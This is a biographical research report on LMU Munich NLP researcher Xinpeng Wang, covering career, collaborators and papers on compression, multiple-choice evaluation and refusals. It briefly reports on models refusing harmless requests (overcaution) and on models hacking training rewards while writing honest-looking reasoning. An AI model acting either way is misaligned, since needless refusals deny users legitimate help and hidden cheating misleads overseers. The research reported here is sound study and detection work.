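# Xinpeng Wang, language-model researcher at LMU Munich: career and work

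## Education, positions and the namesake at Tongji University

Xinpeng Wang is a natural language processing (NLP) researcher who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Wang began a doctorate at LMU Munich in December 2022, supervised by Barbara Plank, who holds the university's Chair for AI and Computational Linguistics. Wang has studied how well a small model can imitate a large one and whether common tests of language models reflect the answers users receive. Since October 2024, Wang has worked on how to stop models from refusing harmless requests and how to detect when they cheat on a task.

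A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model predicts text one token at a time. An instruction-tuned model is a language model trained further to follow requests and answer in conversation. Alignment means making an AI system behave as its designers or users intend.

### From mechanical engineering to language models

According to Wang's CV, Wang studied for a B.Eng. in mechanical engineering at Dalian University of Technology in China from 2014 to 2018, with an exchange year at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) from 2016 to 2017. Wang returned to TUM in 2019 for an M.Sc. in Robotics, Cognition, Intelligence and finished it in 2022.

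Wang began doing research during the master's degree. On a personal homepage, Wang describes working as a student researcher in TUM's Visual Computing & AI lab on indoor scene synthesis, the automatic furnishing of a virtual room. That work led to SceneFormer, a paper with Chandan Yeshwanth and Matthias Nießner that appeared as a preprint in 2020 and as a talk at the 3DV conference in 2021. Wang was also a teaching assistant for TUM's Introduction to Deep Learning course in the summer of 2020 and the following winter.

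Wang's homepage also lists two course projects from 2021. The first, from March, used a set of Atari games to compare two ways of getting a game-playing program to explore: a bonus for reaching situations it has rarely met, and a bonus for reaching those it predicts badly. The second, from July, dealt with word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) that line up across several languages. It is the earliest work on language that Wang lists, a year and a half before the doctorate.

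### Plank's group and its funding

Wang's doctorate is based at MaiNLP (Munich AI & NLP), a research lab in LMU's Center for Information and Language Processing. Plank directs the lab and co-directs the centre. MaiNLP describes its aim as "human-facing NLP", meaning models that cope with variation in language, treat people more fairly and "embrace human label variation". Human label variation occurs because careful people often label the same text differently, for instance when they judge whether a comment is offensive. Many NLP datasets settle such disagreements by majority vote. Wang's second paper at LMU, written only with Plank, starts from the objection that this can discard minority opinions.

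Plank is a co-author of 13 of Wang's 14 works up to 2025, all except SceneFormer. This count is based on rankdblp's *Xinpeng Wang*, which has 22 entries because it lists preprints and their conference versions separately. Wang is the first author of eight works and joint first author of a ninth. Other people led the remaining five, so the nine are a better guide to Wang's main work than the full list.

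Wang's funding also comes largely through Plank. DIALECT, a Consolidator Grant of the European Research Council (ERC), supported both Wang and Plank, according to the acknowledgements of *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), Wang's paper on models that cheat. The MaiNLP lab also lists DIALECT among its funders, along with a Danish research grant, the Bavarian state government, the Bavarian research institute for digital transformation and the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML).

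### The stay at New York University

In 2025 Wang was a visiting researcher at New York University (NYU), with He He as adviser. The LMU-NYU Research Cooperation Program supported the stay. The CV lists it as planned for January to May 2025 and does not record the actual date of return.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* came out of it. The paper proposes TRACE, a method for detecting when a model earns its training reward through a loophole while writing reasoning that looks honest. Wang is the first author, followed by Nitish Joshi, Plank, Rico Angell and He. According to the acknowledgements, NYU's ML2 group gave input at various stages. The experiments ran partly on NYU's high-performance computers. The European group had public research money, while Joshi, Angell and He had separate support from the AI Safety Fund and Open Philanthropy, which fund AI safety work. The paper is the only one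 in the list that Wang wrote with the NYU researchers.

The paper was released as a preprint in October 2025 and then presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, in Rio de Janeiro from 23 to 27 April 2026. MCML's publication list includes it as an oral presentation (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2026).

### Position in 2026

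The latest dated statement of Wang's position is from 8 May 2026, when MCML's *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), a short article about the cheating paper, called Wang an "MCML Junior Member". Bolei Ma, a doctoral candidate at LMU and a frequent co-author, has the same title. The title is therefore consistent with Wang being a doctoral student, but it doesn't prove that Wang was still one on that date.

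Other pages list Wang as a doctoral student, and all of them are harder to date. MaiNLP lists Wang among its research staff, not its alumni, as "PhD student (2022–)", but the newest item in the page's news column is from August 2025. MCML's *Research Group Barbara Plank* lists Wang under PhD students. Its newest news item is a month older, and the same heading includes Robert Litschko, whom MaiNLP lists as a postdoc, so the heading is weak evidence of anyone's exact career stage.

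Wang's own homepage is the least current of these sources. A copy from April 2026 still lists the NYU visit as ongoing, eleven months after its planned end. The newest paper on the page is from ICLR 2025, and the page omits the cheating paper and the two other preprints that Wang co-wrote in 2025.

Wang was probably still a doctoral researcher at LMU in the spring of 2026. Brief searches found no thesis, defence notice or new post. That status may have changed since, especially as Wang will have spent four years on the doctorate by December 2026.

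### Collaborators

The table counts a preprint and its conference version as one paper and runs to the end of 2025.

| Collaborator | Affiliation at the time | Joint papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbara Plank | LMU Munich, head of MaiNLP | 13 | Everything since 2023 |
| Bolei Ma | LMU Munich, student assistant at MaiNLP until 2023, then doctoral student | 4 | Multiple-choice tests (two papers), a survey on measuring values, simulated German survey answers |
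| Frauke Kreuter | LMU Munich, Department of Statistics | 3 | Multiple-choice tests, the survey on measuring values, simulated German survey answers |
| Paul Röttger | Bocconi University, Milan | 3 | Multiple-choice tests (two papers), refusals of harmless requests |
| Chengzhi Hu | LMU Munich, student assistant at MaiNLP | 3 | The same three papers as Röttger |
| Hinrich Schütze | LMU Munich | 2 | Model compression (2023), refusals across languages (2025) |
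| He He, Nitish Joshi, Rico Angell | New York University | 1 | Detection of hidden cheating |

The rows for Röttger and Hu show how Wang came to safety research. Wang, Hu, Röttger, Plank and Ma worked together on both papers about multiple-choice tests, in February and April 2024, and the first paper had other co-authors too. In October 2024 the same group without Ma published a method for reducing needless refusals. Wang therefore moved from testing models to changing them while working with an existing team. The NYU stay came later, so it cannot have caused this move.

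Wang's papers with Ma and Kreuter form another line of work, the closest to survey research. They cover what it means to ask a language model for its opinion and whether a model can stand in for German voters. Kreuter leads the Social Data Science and AI Lab in LMU's statistics department, where Ma is writing a doctoral thesis. Of the four papers with Ma, Wang led one and led or co-led two others, the first paper on multiple-choice tests and the survey on values. Ma led the fourth, the study of German voters, which lists Wang in the middle of the authors.

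Wang and Schütze have co-written two largely unrelated papers. The first, from 2023, is Wang's earliest at LMU. The second appeared in May 2025, the month the NYU visit was due to end. Wang and Schütze wrote it with Plank, Mingyang Wang and Yihong Liu.

### The other Xinpeng Wang

The computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes thirteen people called Xinpeng Wang by number. The LMU researcher is *Xinpeng Wang 0003*. Most of the others work in unrelated fields such as surveying, weaponry or ocean technology, but *Xinpeng Wang 0001*, at Tongji University in Shanghai, could be mistaken for the LMU researcher because the two have published on related subjects in the same year.

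The Tongji researcher led *On the Essence and Prospect: An Investigation of Alignment Approaches for Big Models*, written with co-authors from Microsoft Research Asia and published in 2024 at IJCAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. The paper surveys methods for making large models conform to human preferences and values, and sorts them into reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers) and in-context learning (guiding a model through its prompt alone). It also covers the history of the alignment problem, its mathematical form, and the newer topics of aligning models to individual users and aligning models that handle images as well as text.

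The LMU researcher co-led a different survey in 2024, *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values in Large Language Models*. The homepage marks both Wang and Ma with an asterisk, which usually indicates equal contribution. This survey is about how to find out which values a model displays, while the Tongji survey is about how to give a model the right values. The description "the 2024 survey on values in language models by Xinpeng Wang" fits both.

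Author-year citations make the two namesakes harder to tell apart. "Wang et al., 2024" may refer to the Tongji survey, either of the LMU papers on multiple-choice tests, or the preprint on refusals. The LMU survey is cited as "Ma et al., 2024" because Ma is the first author, so it is easy to miss when searching for Wang's papers.

LMU's own publication repository is another source of confusion. Its list from April 2026 has only two papers under the name Xinpeng Wang (LMU Munich, 2026). One is the 2023 study of model compression with Schütze and Plank, which is certainly the LMU researcher's. The other is *Open-Domain Dialogue Generation Grounded with Dynamic Multi-form Knowledge Fusion*, a paper on chatbots that draw on outside knowledge, by Feifei Xu, Shanlin Zhou, Yunpu Ma, Xinpeng Wang, Wenkai Zhang and Zhisong Li. It appeared in April 2022 at DASFAA, a database conference.

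Several things speak against the LMU researcher as its author:

- Shanlin Zhou is also a co-author of the Tongji survey.
- None of the five co-authors turns up on any of the 14 works described above. (The "Ma" here is Yunpu Ma. The regular collaborator is Bolei Ma.)
- In April 2022 the LMU researcher had not yet started at LMU, and the only publication to date was on furnishing virtual rooms.
- dblp does not include the paper in its list for number 0003.

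The repository's grouping is weak evidence that the LMU researcher wrote the paper. It omits most of Wang's LMU papers, which suggests that nobody has curated it as a personal bibliography, and a university's repository could include a paper because of any one of its authors. Taken together, the evidence makes the Tongji researcher the more likely author. But the repository entry lists no affiliations, the author could be a third Xinpeng Wang, and a shared co-author is only indirect evidence, so the paper should stay unassigned until someone compares the affiliations printed on it. The account of Wang's research in this report does not rely on the paper.

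The e-mail address and affiliation on the first page are the best evidence of which Xinpeng Wang wrote any other paper. The LMU researcher's would be at LMU or MCML, at TUM for work before the doctorate, or possibly at NYU for work from 2025. Co-authors are the next best evidence. Plank's name almost certainly indicates the LMU researcher, whose listed papers since 2023 all include it, while co-authors from Microsoft Research Asia suggest the Tongji researcher. The subject doesn't help, since both write about alignment.

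The dblp number is the quickest check, but someone has to keep the page up to date. One copy of the page for 0003 ends in January 2025, before the cheating paper existed. For papers at computational-linguistics conferences, readers can also check the ACL Anthology, the field's open archive. Its page for the LMU author, *Xinpeng Wang*, has a notice at the top that other people have similar names.

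## Early experiments on building and compressing models

Wang's first papers compare different ways of building, training or shrinking neural networks by testing each version on the same data. Such tests can establish that one method beats another on that data, but not that the ranking will hold for later or larger models. Other researchers have since published results relevant to that question for the two compression studies.

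### Furnishing rooms with a transformer

Wang started in computer vision. *SceneFormer* (Wang, Yeshwanth and Nießner, 2020) used transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, to furnish empty rooms. A transformer predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, using a mechanism called attention to weigh how much each of those items matters.

Some earlier systems worked from images of the room seen from above. Others needed a fixed list of relations between objects, such as "next to" or "on top of". SceneFormer treats a room as a list of objects, much as a language model treats a sentence as a list of words, and learns the relations from the data. Four transformers add each object in turn:

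1. One chooses the category, such as a bed or a lamp.
2. One chooses the angle, in whole degrees.
3. One chooses the position, as three coordinates from 0 to 255.
4. One chooses the length, width and height.

The program then takes the 3D model closest in size from a library and tries others if that one collides with something already in the room. The user supplies a floor plan with doors and windows or, in another version of the system, a short text description.

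The data came from 6,351 bedrooms and 1,099 living rooms designed by people. Four transformers that split the work predicted the next item correctly 51.5% of the time, compared with 37.0% for a single transformer.

The team showed 30 people in each comparison pairs of images and asked which room looked more realistic. They preferred SceneFormer to FastSynth, the best earlier system, 53.9% of the time for bedrooms and 56.7% for living rooms. The bedroom result has a range of ±6.5 points, which includes an even split, as do the ranges for the bedroom comparisons with two other systems. The evidence for living rooms is stronger because all three ranges stay above 50%. SceneFormer's speed advantage is clearer, at 1.48 seconds per room compared with 1.85 for FastSynth and 240 for the slowest system.

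The text version of SceneFormer included 84.8% of the described objects in its bedrooms when it represented words with BERT, a language model from Google, but only 58.1% with GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Placing the objects was harder, and even with BERT only 46.4% of the spatial relations in the bedrooms matched the text. A program wrote all the descriptions from fixed templates, so these scores don't measure how well SceneFormer would handle a request in a person's own words.

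Other researchers have continued to work on text-guided furnishing. *SceneNAT* (2026) still cites SceneFormer, along with newer systems such as LLplace, which uses a large language model to lay out and edit rooms. Wang moved on to research on BERT itself.

### Distilling BERT

Wang's first paper at LMU, *How to Distill your BERT* (Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2023), was about distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Earlier papers had tested their methods under different conditions and reached contradictory results, so this one compared the common methods in the same setup.

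They varied the training objective, which had the student copy the teacher's final predictions, its internal representations ("hidden states") or its attention patterns. They also varied the student's starting point. A three-layer student began with copies of three of the teacher's twelve layers, such as the lowest three or layers 4, 8 and 12.

Starting from the lowest layers was significantly better for students that copied predictions or hidden states. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, students that copied only predictions scored 86.2% starting from the lowest layers and 66.5% starting from layers 4, 8 and 12. (These figures are from the results table, but the paper's text gives 85.9% and 68.1%.) Copying only predictions and starting from the lowest layers also had the best average over seven tasks, 79.4. Students that copied attention did about equally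 well from any starting point.

The advantage of starting from the teacher's lower layers mostly disappeared when a six-layer student was trained on general text before any task. When it learned to copy only the teacher's predictions, the student averaged 79.6 starting from the teacher's first six layers and 79.3 starting from random weights. The paper does not establish why lower layers help.

Students that copied hidden states or attention started with weights from the same teacher layers they learned to imitate, so the starting weights and the layers to imitate changed together. The starting weights are the more likely cause of the gain, because it was largest for students that copied only predictions and therefore imitated no intermediate layers. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that the choice of layers to imitate had surprisingly little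 effect.

Later work on other models does not support a general rule of starting from the teacher's lower layers. *GUIDE* (2025) compared ways to initialise a student with 400 million parameters. Using the teacher's first several layers closed 6.6% of the gap between student and teacher, the worst result of the options tested. Using just the first layer and the table of word embeddings closed 26.5%. These scores measured how well the student predicted text, while Wang's students classified sentences, so both results can be right.

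*KDFP* (2026) reports more discouraging results for copied layers in general. Students made by cutting layers out of the teacher did so badly with limited training that the researchers left them out of the main results and used small, separately pretrained models instead.

### Learning from annotators who disagree

Wang's second paper at LMU was about the cost of labels. It builds on MaiNLP's interest in human label variation. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that much of this variation is genuine rather than error, and comes from disagreement, subjectivity or questions with several plausible answers. Two people can reasonably disagree about whether a tweet is hateful, while a third may have misread it. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) centers on this distinction, treating genuine differences as signal and mistakes as noise.

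In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) used a design from earlier work in which a model has a separate output "head" for each annotator. The heads share the same BERT model, and each learns to predict one annotator's labels. The majority vote among the heads is the overall prediction, and the spread of their votes estimates how much people would disagree about the text.

Such a model needs many labels from each person, and labels cost money. Active learning is a way to buy fewer. The model trains on a small set of labels, picks the ones it wants next, trains again and repeats. In ACTOR, the model chooses both a text and the person who should label it. Wang and Plank compared five rules for this choice:

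- **Random:** pick any text and annotator.
- **Individual entropy:** pick the text and annotator for which that annotator's head is least certain. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each label. With two labels it is highest at 50:50.
- **Group entropy:** add up the normalised outputs of all the heads, and pick the text for which the combined prediction is least certain.
- **Vote variance:** pick the text on which the heads' votes are most divided.
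- **Mixed:** add the individual and group entropies.

They tested the rules on two hate-speech datasets. HS-Brexit has 1,120 English tweets about Brexit and immigration, and the same six people labelled every tweet. The Gab Hate Corpus has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with at least three labels per post from a pool of 18 annotators.

The model with separate heads predicted the majority label about as well as the best ordinary model and was much better at estimating where people would disagree. Its scores levelled off after about 25 of 90 rounds of labelling, or around 30% of the budget, which is the basis for the claim of saving "up to 70%". In the paper's example, the vote-variance rule reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 52.3, or 94% of the 55.8 from full training, so "comparable" performance still involves a small loss.

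Part of the saving probably comes from extra labels no longer helping after a while, rather than from how the labels are chosen. On the Gab data, all five selection rules, including random choice, gave similar results for predicting the majority label. On HS-Brexit, random choice was slightly better than group entropy at estimating disagreement. Wang and Plank recommend group entropy because it did reasonably well on both datasets.

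The labelling budget for Gab is also hard to reconstruct. The paper gives a batch size of 200 labels and describes the data as fully labelled after about 90 rounds. That is about 18,000 labels, but the corpus must contain at least 83,000. Either the experiment used only part of the corpus or the batches were larger than stated. The HS-Brexit figures are easier to reconcile because 90 rounds of 60 labels make 5,400 of the 6,720 available, which would leave about a fifth for testing.

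The experiment simulated the purchases by revealing existing labels in stages. A real project would have to identify each annotator and keep them available long enough to model them. Wang and Plank also leave open whether the estimates of disagreement would hold for new people. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) found a related limit in their own method, which worked well only with a sufficiently large and diverse pool of annotators.

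ACTOR was one of several attempts at the problem. In *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) trained a model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a text, and cut the number of labels needed by at least 24% on average. The two studies used different datasets, so their percentages can't be used to judge which method is better. Wang later co-authored a 2024 study on whether language models can approximate the spread of human judgments.

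### Removing layers from Llama 3

Wang continued to work on compression after moving to testing language models. In May 2024, a month after the second paper on multiple-choice tests, *FinerCut* by Zhang, Li and colleagues presented a new way to shrink models. MCML's publication list places it at a compression workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December. Wang's part in the paper was probably secondary, because Wang is third of eight authors, behind two who share first place, and the publication list on Wang's homepage omits it.

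FinerCut makes a model smaller by pruning, which means removing parts of it. Pruning takes much less computation than distillation. As Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, distillation requires the large teacher model to process a large amount of text.

A transformer consists of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward layer processes each token separately. Earlier methods such as ShortGPT removed whole blocks, but FinerCut can remove either layer alone. It tries removing each candidate layer, measures how much the model's next-token predictions change, and removes the layer that changes them least. It then repeats the process on the remaining layers. Checking every combination of layers would take far too long,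 so FinerCut removes one layer at a time and may miss the best combination. The method needs only ten text samples and no retraining.

The table shows average accuracy on eight tasks after removing a quarter of the layers. SliceGPT shrinks layers instead of removing them, so its quarter is the size of the cut.

| Method | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
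| No pruning | 68.0 | 75.5 |
| FinerCut | 60.1 | 74.1 |
| SliceGPT | 42.5 | 57.6 |
| ShortGPT | 40.6 | 71.0 |
| Gromov and colleagues' method | 40.6 | 70.7 |

FinerCut came first on both models, but its lead over the next-best method fell from 17.6 points to 3.1. SliceGPT was second on the smaller model and last on the larger one, so a method's rank can change even between two sizes of the same model. No code was available for ShortGPT or for the method of Gromov and colleagues, so Zhang and colleagues had to reimplement both from the published descriptions.

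FinerCut mostly removed attention layers from the later part of the models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it could remove 34 of the 80 attention layers and keep 99% of the performance. Removing a quarter of the layers cut the time per sample by about 22%, from 9.50 to 7.42 seconds, and memory use by about 13%, from 134 to 116 GB.

The accuracy scores probably overstate how good the pruned models are. On the 8-billion-parameter model, FinerCut kept 88% of the average accuracy, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, doubled from 11.3 to 23.1. None of the eight tasks required a long written solution, and later studies found that pruning does the most harm on tasks that do. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even one or two layers can cause long reasoning to break down. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026)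 tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters by removing one layer at a time, and found that performance fell far more in mathematics and coding than in summarisation.

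## Studies of whether language-model tests measure what models say

Wang's compression studies used standard tests to rank models. In February 2024, Wang and several co-authors began examining the tests themselves, starting with whether the answer a tester records matches the one a user would read.

### First-token evaluation

Multiple-choice questions are popular for testing language models because a program can mark them. MMLU, a widely used test, has four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US history. But a language model produces free text, so the tester needs a way to turn its output into one of the options.

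First-token evaluation gets a model's answer to a multiple-choice question without a full reply. The tester enters the question and records the option letter that the model gives the highest probability as its first output token. This saves compute, because the model computes only one token, and nobody has to write rules for parsing replies. It also suited older models, which followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were often impossible to interpret.

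Instruction-tuned models can answer in words, and they often start with something other than a letter. The option a model chooses in its full reply is its text answer. This invented example shows how the two answers can differ:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.02 |
| B | 0.05 |
| C | 0.03 |
| My | 0.85 |
| All others | 0.05 |

The scorer compares only the three letters and records B, but the model then writes "My answer is C". Some scorers also rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. This would give B 50%, which obscures that the three letters together had only 10% of the probability.

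### How often the two answers differ

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured the mismatch between test results and what models say in six instruction-tuned models of the 2023 to 2024 generation: Llama 2 from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. The main test used 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew Research Center survey questions. The team asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and tried four versions of the instructions.

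They labelled 2,070 replies by hand and used them to fine-tune and test a Mistral model that classified the text answers.

The first-token and text answers differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Some mismatches occurred because first-token evaluation recorded an option even when the model refused to answer, as the smallest Llama 2 did for up to 51.4% of the questions. Many others did not involve refusals. Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

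The format of the prompt also affected the scores. When the instructions included a sample question with the answer "C", first-token evaluation recorded C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, while the model's text answers were spread more evenly.

### Whether text answers are more stable

A mismatch alone doesn't establish which answer is the better measure. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested which one changes less when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They used four models of the same generation and altered MMLU questions in five ways:

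- replacing letters to create typos
- scrambling the letters within words
- swapping words
- reordering the options
- adding three options: "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know"

Reordering the options had the largest effect of the first four changes. The table's last two columns give the entropy of the answers after reordering, which is zero if the model always gives the same answer.

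| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token / text | Entropy, first token / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2 / 53.6 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2 / 47.6 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9 / 43.1 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2 / 50.8 | 0.87 / 0.56 |

Text answers were more stable than first-token answers for every model except Mistral, where the two were about equal. The team also applied PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for particular option letters and corrects for it. Even after this correction, first-token answers had more letter bias than text answers for Gemma and the smaller Llama 2, the two models with mismatch rates above 50%.

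The evidence linking mismatch to instability comes from only four models. Refusals also complicate the bias measure. The smaller Llama 2 refused all 895 questions in the "moral scenarios" subject, so it never chose a letter and got a perfect score for letter bias there. The two papers also aren't fully independent, since *My Answer is C* used the classifier from *Look at the Text* for its MMLU results.

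### The cost of reading replies

Reading text answers takes more work than comparing probabilities. The model has to write a reply, people have to label examples, and the classifier can misclassify the reply. *Look at the Text* responds to this objection by comparing the classifier with the alternatives. Simple pattern matching needs new rules for each model's style, and using a commercial model such as GPT-4 to classify replies is expensive and hard to reproduce. Other researchers can reuse a small open model once it has been trained.

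The accuracy figures mostly support this reply. In *My Answer is C*, the trained classifier was right 99% of the time, compared with 55% for string matching and 35% for the same kind of Mistral model without extra training or examples. With only 80 labelled responses, the classifier reached 96%.

The best two classifiers in *Look at the Text* averaged over 99% accuracy, and they did well on Gemma's replies even though their training data had none. Their average fell to about 97% when the team trained them on replies to opinion questions and tested them on MMLU. They were wrong about 12% of the time on one set, Llama 2's replies to questions with extra options. Wang and colleagues warn that Gemma's replies follow a regular pattern, so doing well on them doesn't guarantee that the classifiers will do well on a model with a very different style.

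A 1% error rate is far too small to explain mismatches of 35% or more, but it matters for small differences, such as the 0.4 points between Mistral's two accuracy scores.

### Surveys and human disagreement

The first-token question arose from the work of social scientists and computer scientists, who had both recently started giving language models questionnaires written for people. Several of the resulting studies treated the most probable option letter as the model's opinion. *My Answer is C*, with Kreuter and Ma among its authors, tested this method on survey questions. Wang's other papers on opinions and human judgments followed later in 2024.

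*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 67 works on the subject. Wang co-led the review and is second of its seven authors. It describes an attitude as a lasting orientation towards something, an opinion as the visible expression of an attitude, and values as broader, usually more stable beliefs that guide behaviour.

The review's main finding is that the methods are too fragile for their results to be taken at face value. Changing the wording of a prompt, the order of the options or the way of extracting an answer can change which opinion a model appears to hold. Ma and Wang's team therefore want every such evaluation to include extensive robustness tests. They also concede that Wang's own approach, training classifiers on labelled replies, takes a lot of human effort and may not carry over to other settings.

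#### Simulated German voters

Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, tested whether models can stand in for survey respondents. The paper appeared at ACL 2025, and Wang is fourth of eight authors. The team gave three models the age, gender, region, education, vocational training and preferred party of real participants in a German election study, and asked them to name the most important problem facing Germany in a short sentence. Following Wang's method, the team labelled 1,500 replies and trained a classifier to sort the rest into 16 topics. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.93.

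The main result is that Llama 2 reproduced the views of Green and Left supporters better than those of the right-wing AfD's supporters. Llama 2 and Mixtral were almost equally close to the survey overall, but Llama 2's answers were about as varied as people's, while Mixtral's were more uniform. Gemma did worst, and it mentioned COVID-19 in 42% of its answers for November 2019, before the pandemic.

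Even Llama 2's answers could vary much less than those of the people surveyed. For spring 2020, the model's answers had an entropy of 0.58, compared with 2.02 for the survey responses.

The paper's claim that Llama 2 represented the population less well in survey rounds with more varied answers contradicts its own figures. The correlation between variety and distance from the survey was −0.35, which means that the distance tended to be smaller when answers were more varied. With only ten rounds, the relationship is weak in any case.

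#### Predicting how people will disagree

*Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen et al., 2024), with Wang as second author, studies human label variation, which was also the subject of ACTOR. The team used natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For 341 sentence pairs, they had labels from 100 crowd workers, plus labels and written explanations from four language experts. They tested whether the experts' explanations could help a model predict the distribution of the crowd workers' labels.

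The experts' explanations brought both models closer to the human distribution, especially Mixtral. When the prompt included the explanations and labels, Mixtral's KL divergence from that distribution (lower is closer) fell from 0.434 to 0.217, while Llama 3's fell only from 0.231 to 0.214.

KL divergence can be misleading here, because a guess that gives each label an equal share for every pair scores 0.364, better than Mixtral without explanations. Chen's team therefore added distance correlation, which compares the pattern across the whole dataset and gives the equal-shares guess a score of zero. On this measure, explanations raised Mixtral's score from 0.593 to 0.709 and Llama 3's from 0.677 to 0.802, so the improvement is not just an artifact of KL divergence.

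The study relies on first-token probabilities because it needed a distribution over the labels, which a single text answer doesn't provide. *My Answer is C* had warned a few months earlier against relying on these probabilities alone. The team also told the models to start their answers with a letter and averaged the results over all six orders of the options. A follow-up, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), found that explanations written by a model worked about as well as human ones, which would make the approach cheaper.

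### Later findings and current scoring

Research since 2024 confirms that first-token scores can mislead, but also shows that testers can often correct them without reading full replies. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply, ending in "my answer is:", and then compared the probabilities of the option letters. In the invented example above, this would skip the word "My" and measure the probabilities when the model is about to name its choice.

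Across eight models and 14 tests, prefilling raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on the model. The largest gain was for Gemma 2, which went from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU. A better instruction alone brought it to 70.2%, so most of that gain didn't require prefilling. But for several other models, the same kind of instruction lowered many scores, while prefilling raised them.

Cappelletti and colleagues also describe replies such as "A possible answer could be C", which start with a valid option letter that isn't the model's choice. A simple check for option letters would miss this problem.

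*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), which Plank co-wrote without Wang, compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten models, using 32 million simulated responses. Restricting the model's output to a valid option in a fixed format worked best overall. Compared with first-token evaluation, it raised F1 scores for predicting individuals' votes by 0.148 on a US survey and by 0.242 and 0.218 on two German ones. Letting the model write freely and then classifying the reply raised them less, by 0.127, 0.215 and 0.184, and took orders of magnitude more computing. Prefilling gave mixed results.

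This limits the advice to read the text but does not contradict the mismatch finding. Ahnert and colleagues wanted to predict people's answers, while Wang's team wanted to know how a model would answer a user. A restricted format suits the second purpose less well because it can prevent the model from refusing.

Newer models may also have less of a mismatch on ordinary questions. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models reading-comprehension questions with clear instructions to answer A, B, C or D. In every case where the researchers could extract a written answer, it matched the most probable letter. The test covered only one model family and one kind of question, but the result is far from the 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2.

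The same models failed on a more complicated prompt. They had to predict how many of 100 readers would correctly answer a quoted multiple-choice question, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The models started by answering the quoted question instead. On one Qwen3 model, a letter was the most probable first token in 118 of 120 cases, and none of the permitted numbers ever was. The scorer still computed a forecast from the numbers' tiny probabilities. On average across the three models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Prefilling the reply made them moderately informative.

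There is still no standard way to score multiple-choice answers. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), two of the most common methods are comparing the probabilities of the option letters and having a second model extract the choice from a free-form reply. For models that write out their reasoning first, Ahnert's team read the first token after the reasoning ends.

Open-source evaluation software still uses similar shortcuts when one model judges another's work. Guo and colleagues found that 12 of the 44 judge set-ups in AlpacaEval read probabilities over a fixed set of answers. In OpenCompass, 27 of 131 set-ups quote a question with lettered options and read the first A or B in the judge's reply. AI companies may use other methods for the scores they announce.

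Guo's team recommend adding up the probabilities of all the permitted answers before trusting a score, and they treat a median total below 0.5 as a warning. The total in the invented example is 0.10.

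## Interventions on trained models: refusals and hidden reward hacking

### Refusals of harmless requests

After the papers on multiple-choice tests, Wang studied false refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. An example is refusing to answer "how do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues reduced false refusals by editing models without retraining them. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern in those numbers. Earlier researchers had found a direction that controls refusal in general, but removing it makes a model answer harmful requests too. Wang's team looked for a direction behind false refusals, separated it from the direction behind correct refusals, and removed only the part specific to false refusals.

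Llama 2 7B then answered 65.6% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, up from 14.8%. On hard questions from XSTest, which the team had not used to find the direction, the figure rose from 13.6% to 42.4%. The share of harmful requests it answered also rose, from 1.6% to 5.4%, so the separation was imperfect. The team chose the direction using first-token probabilities, despite Wang's earlier findings about them, and lists this as something to improve. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction accounts for refusal.

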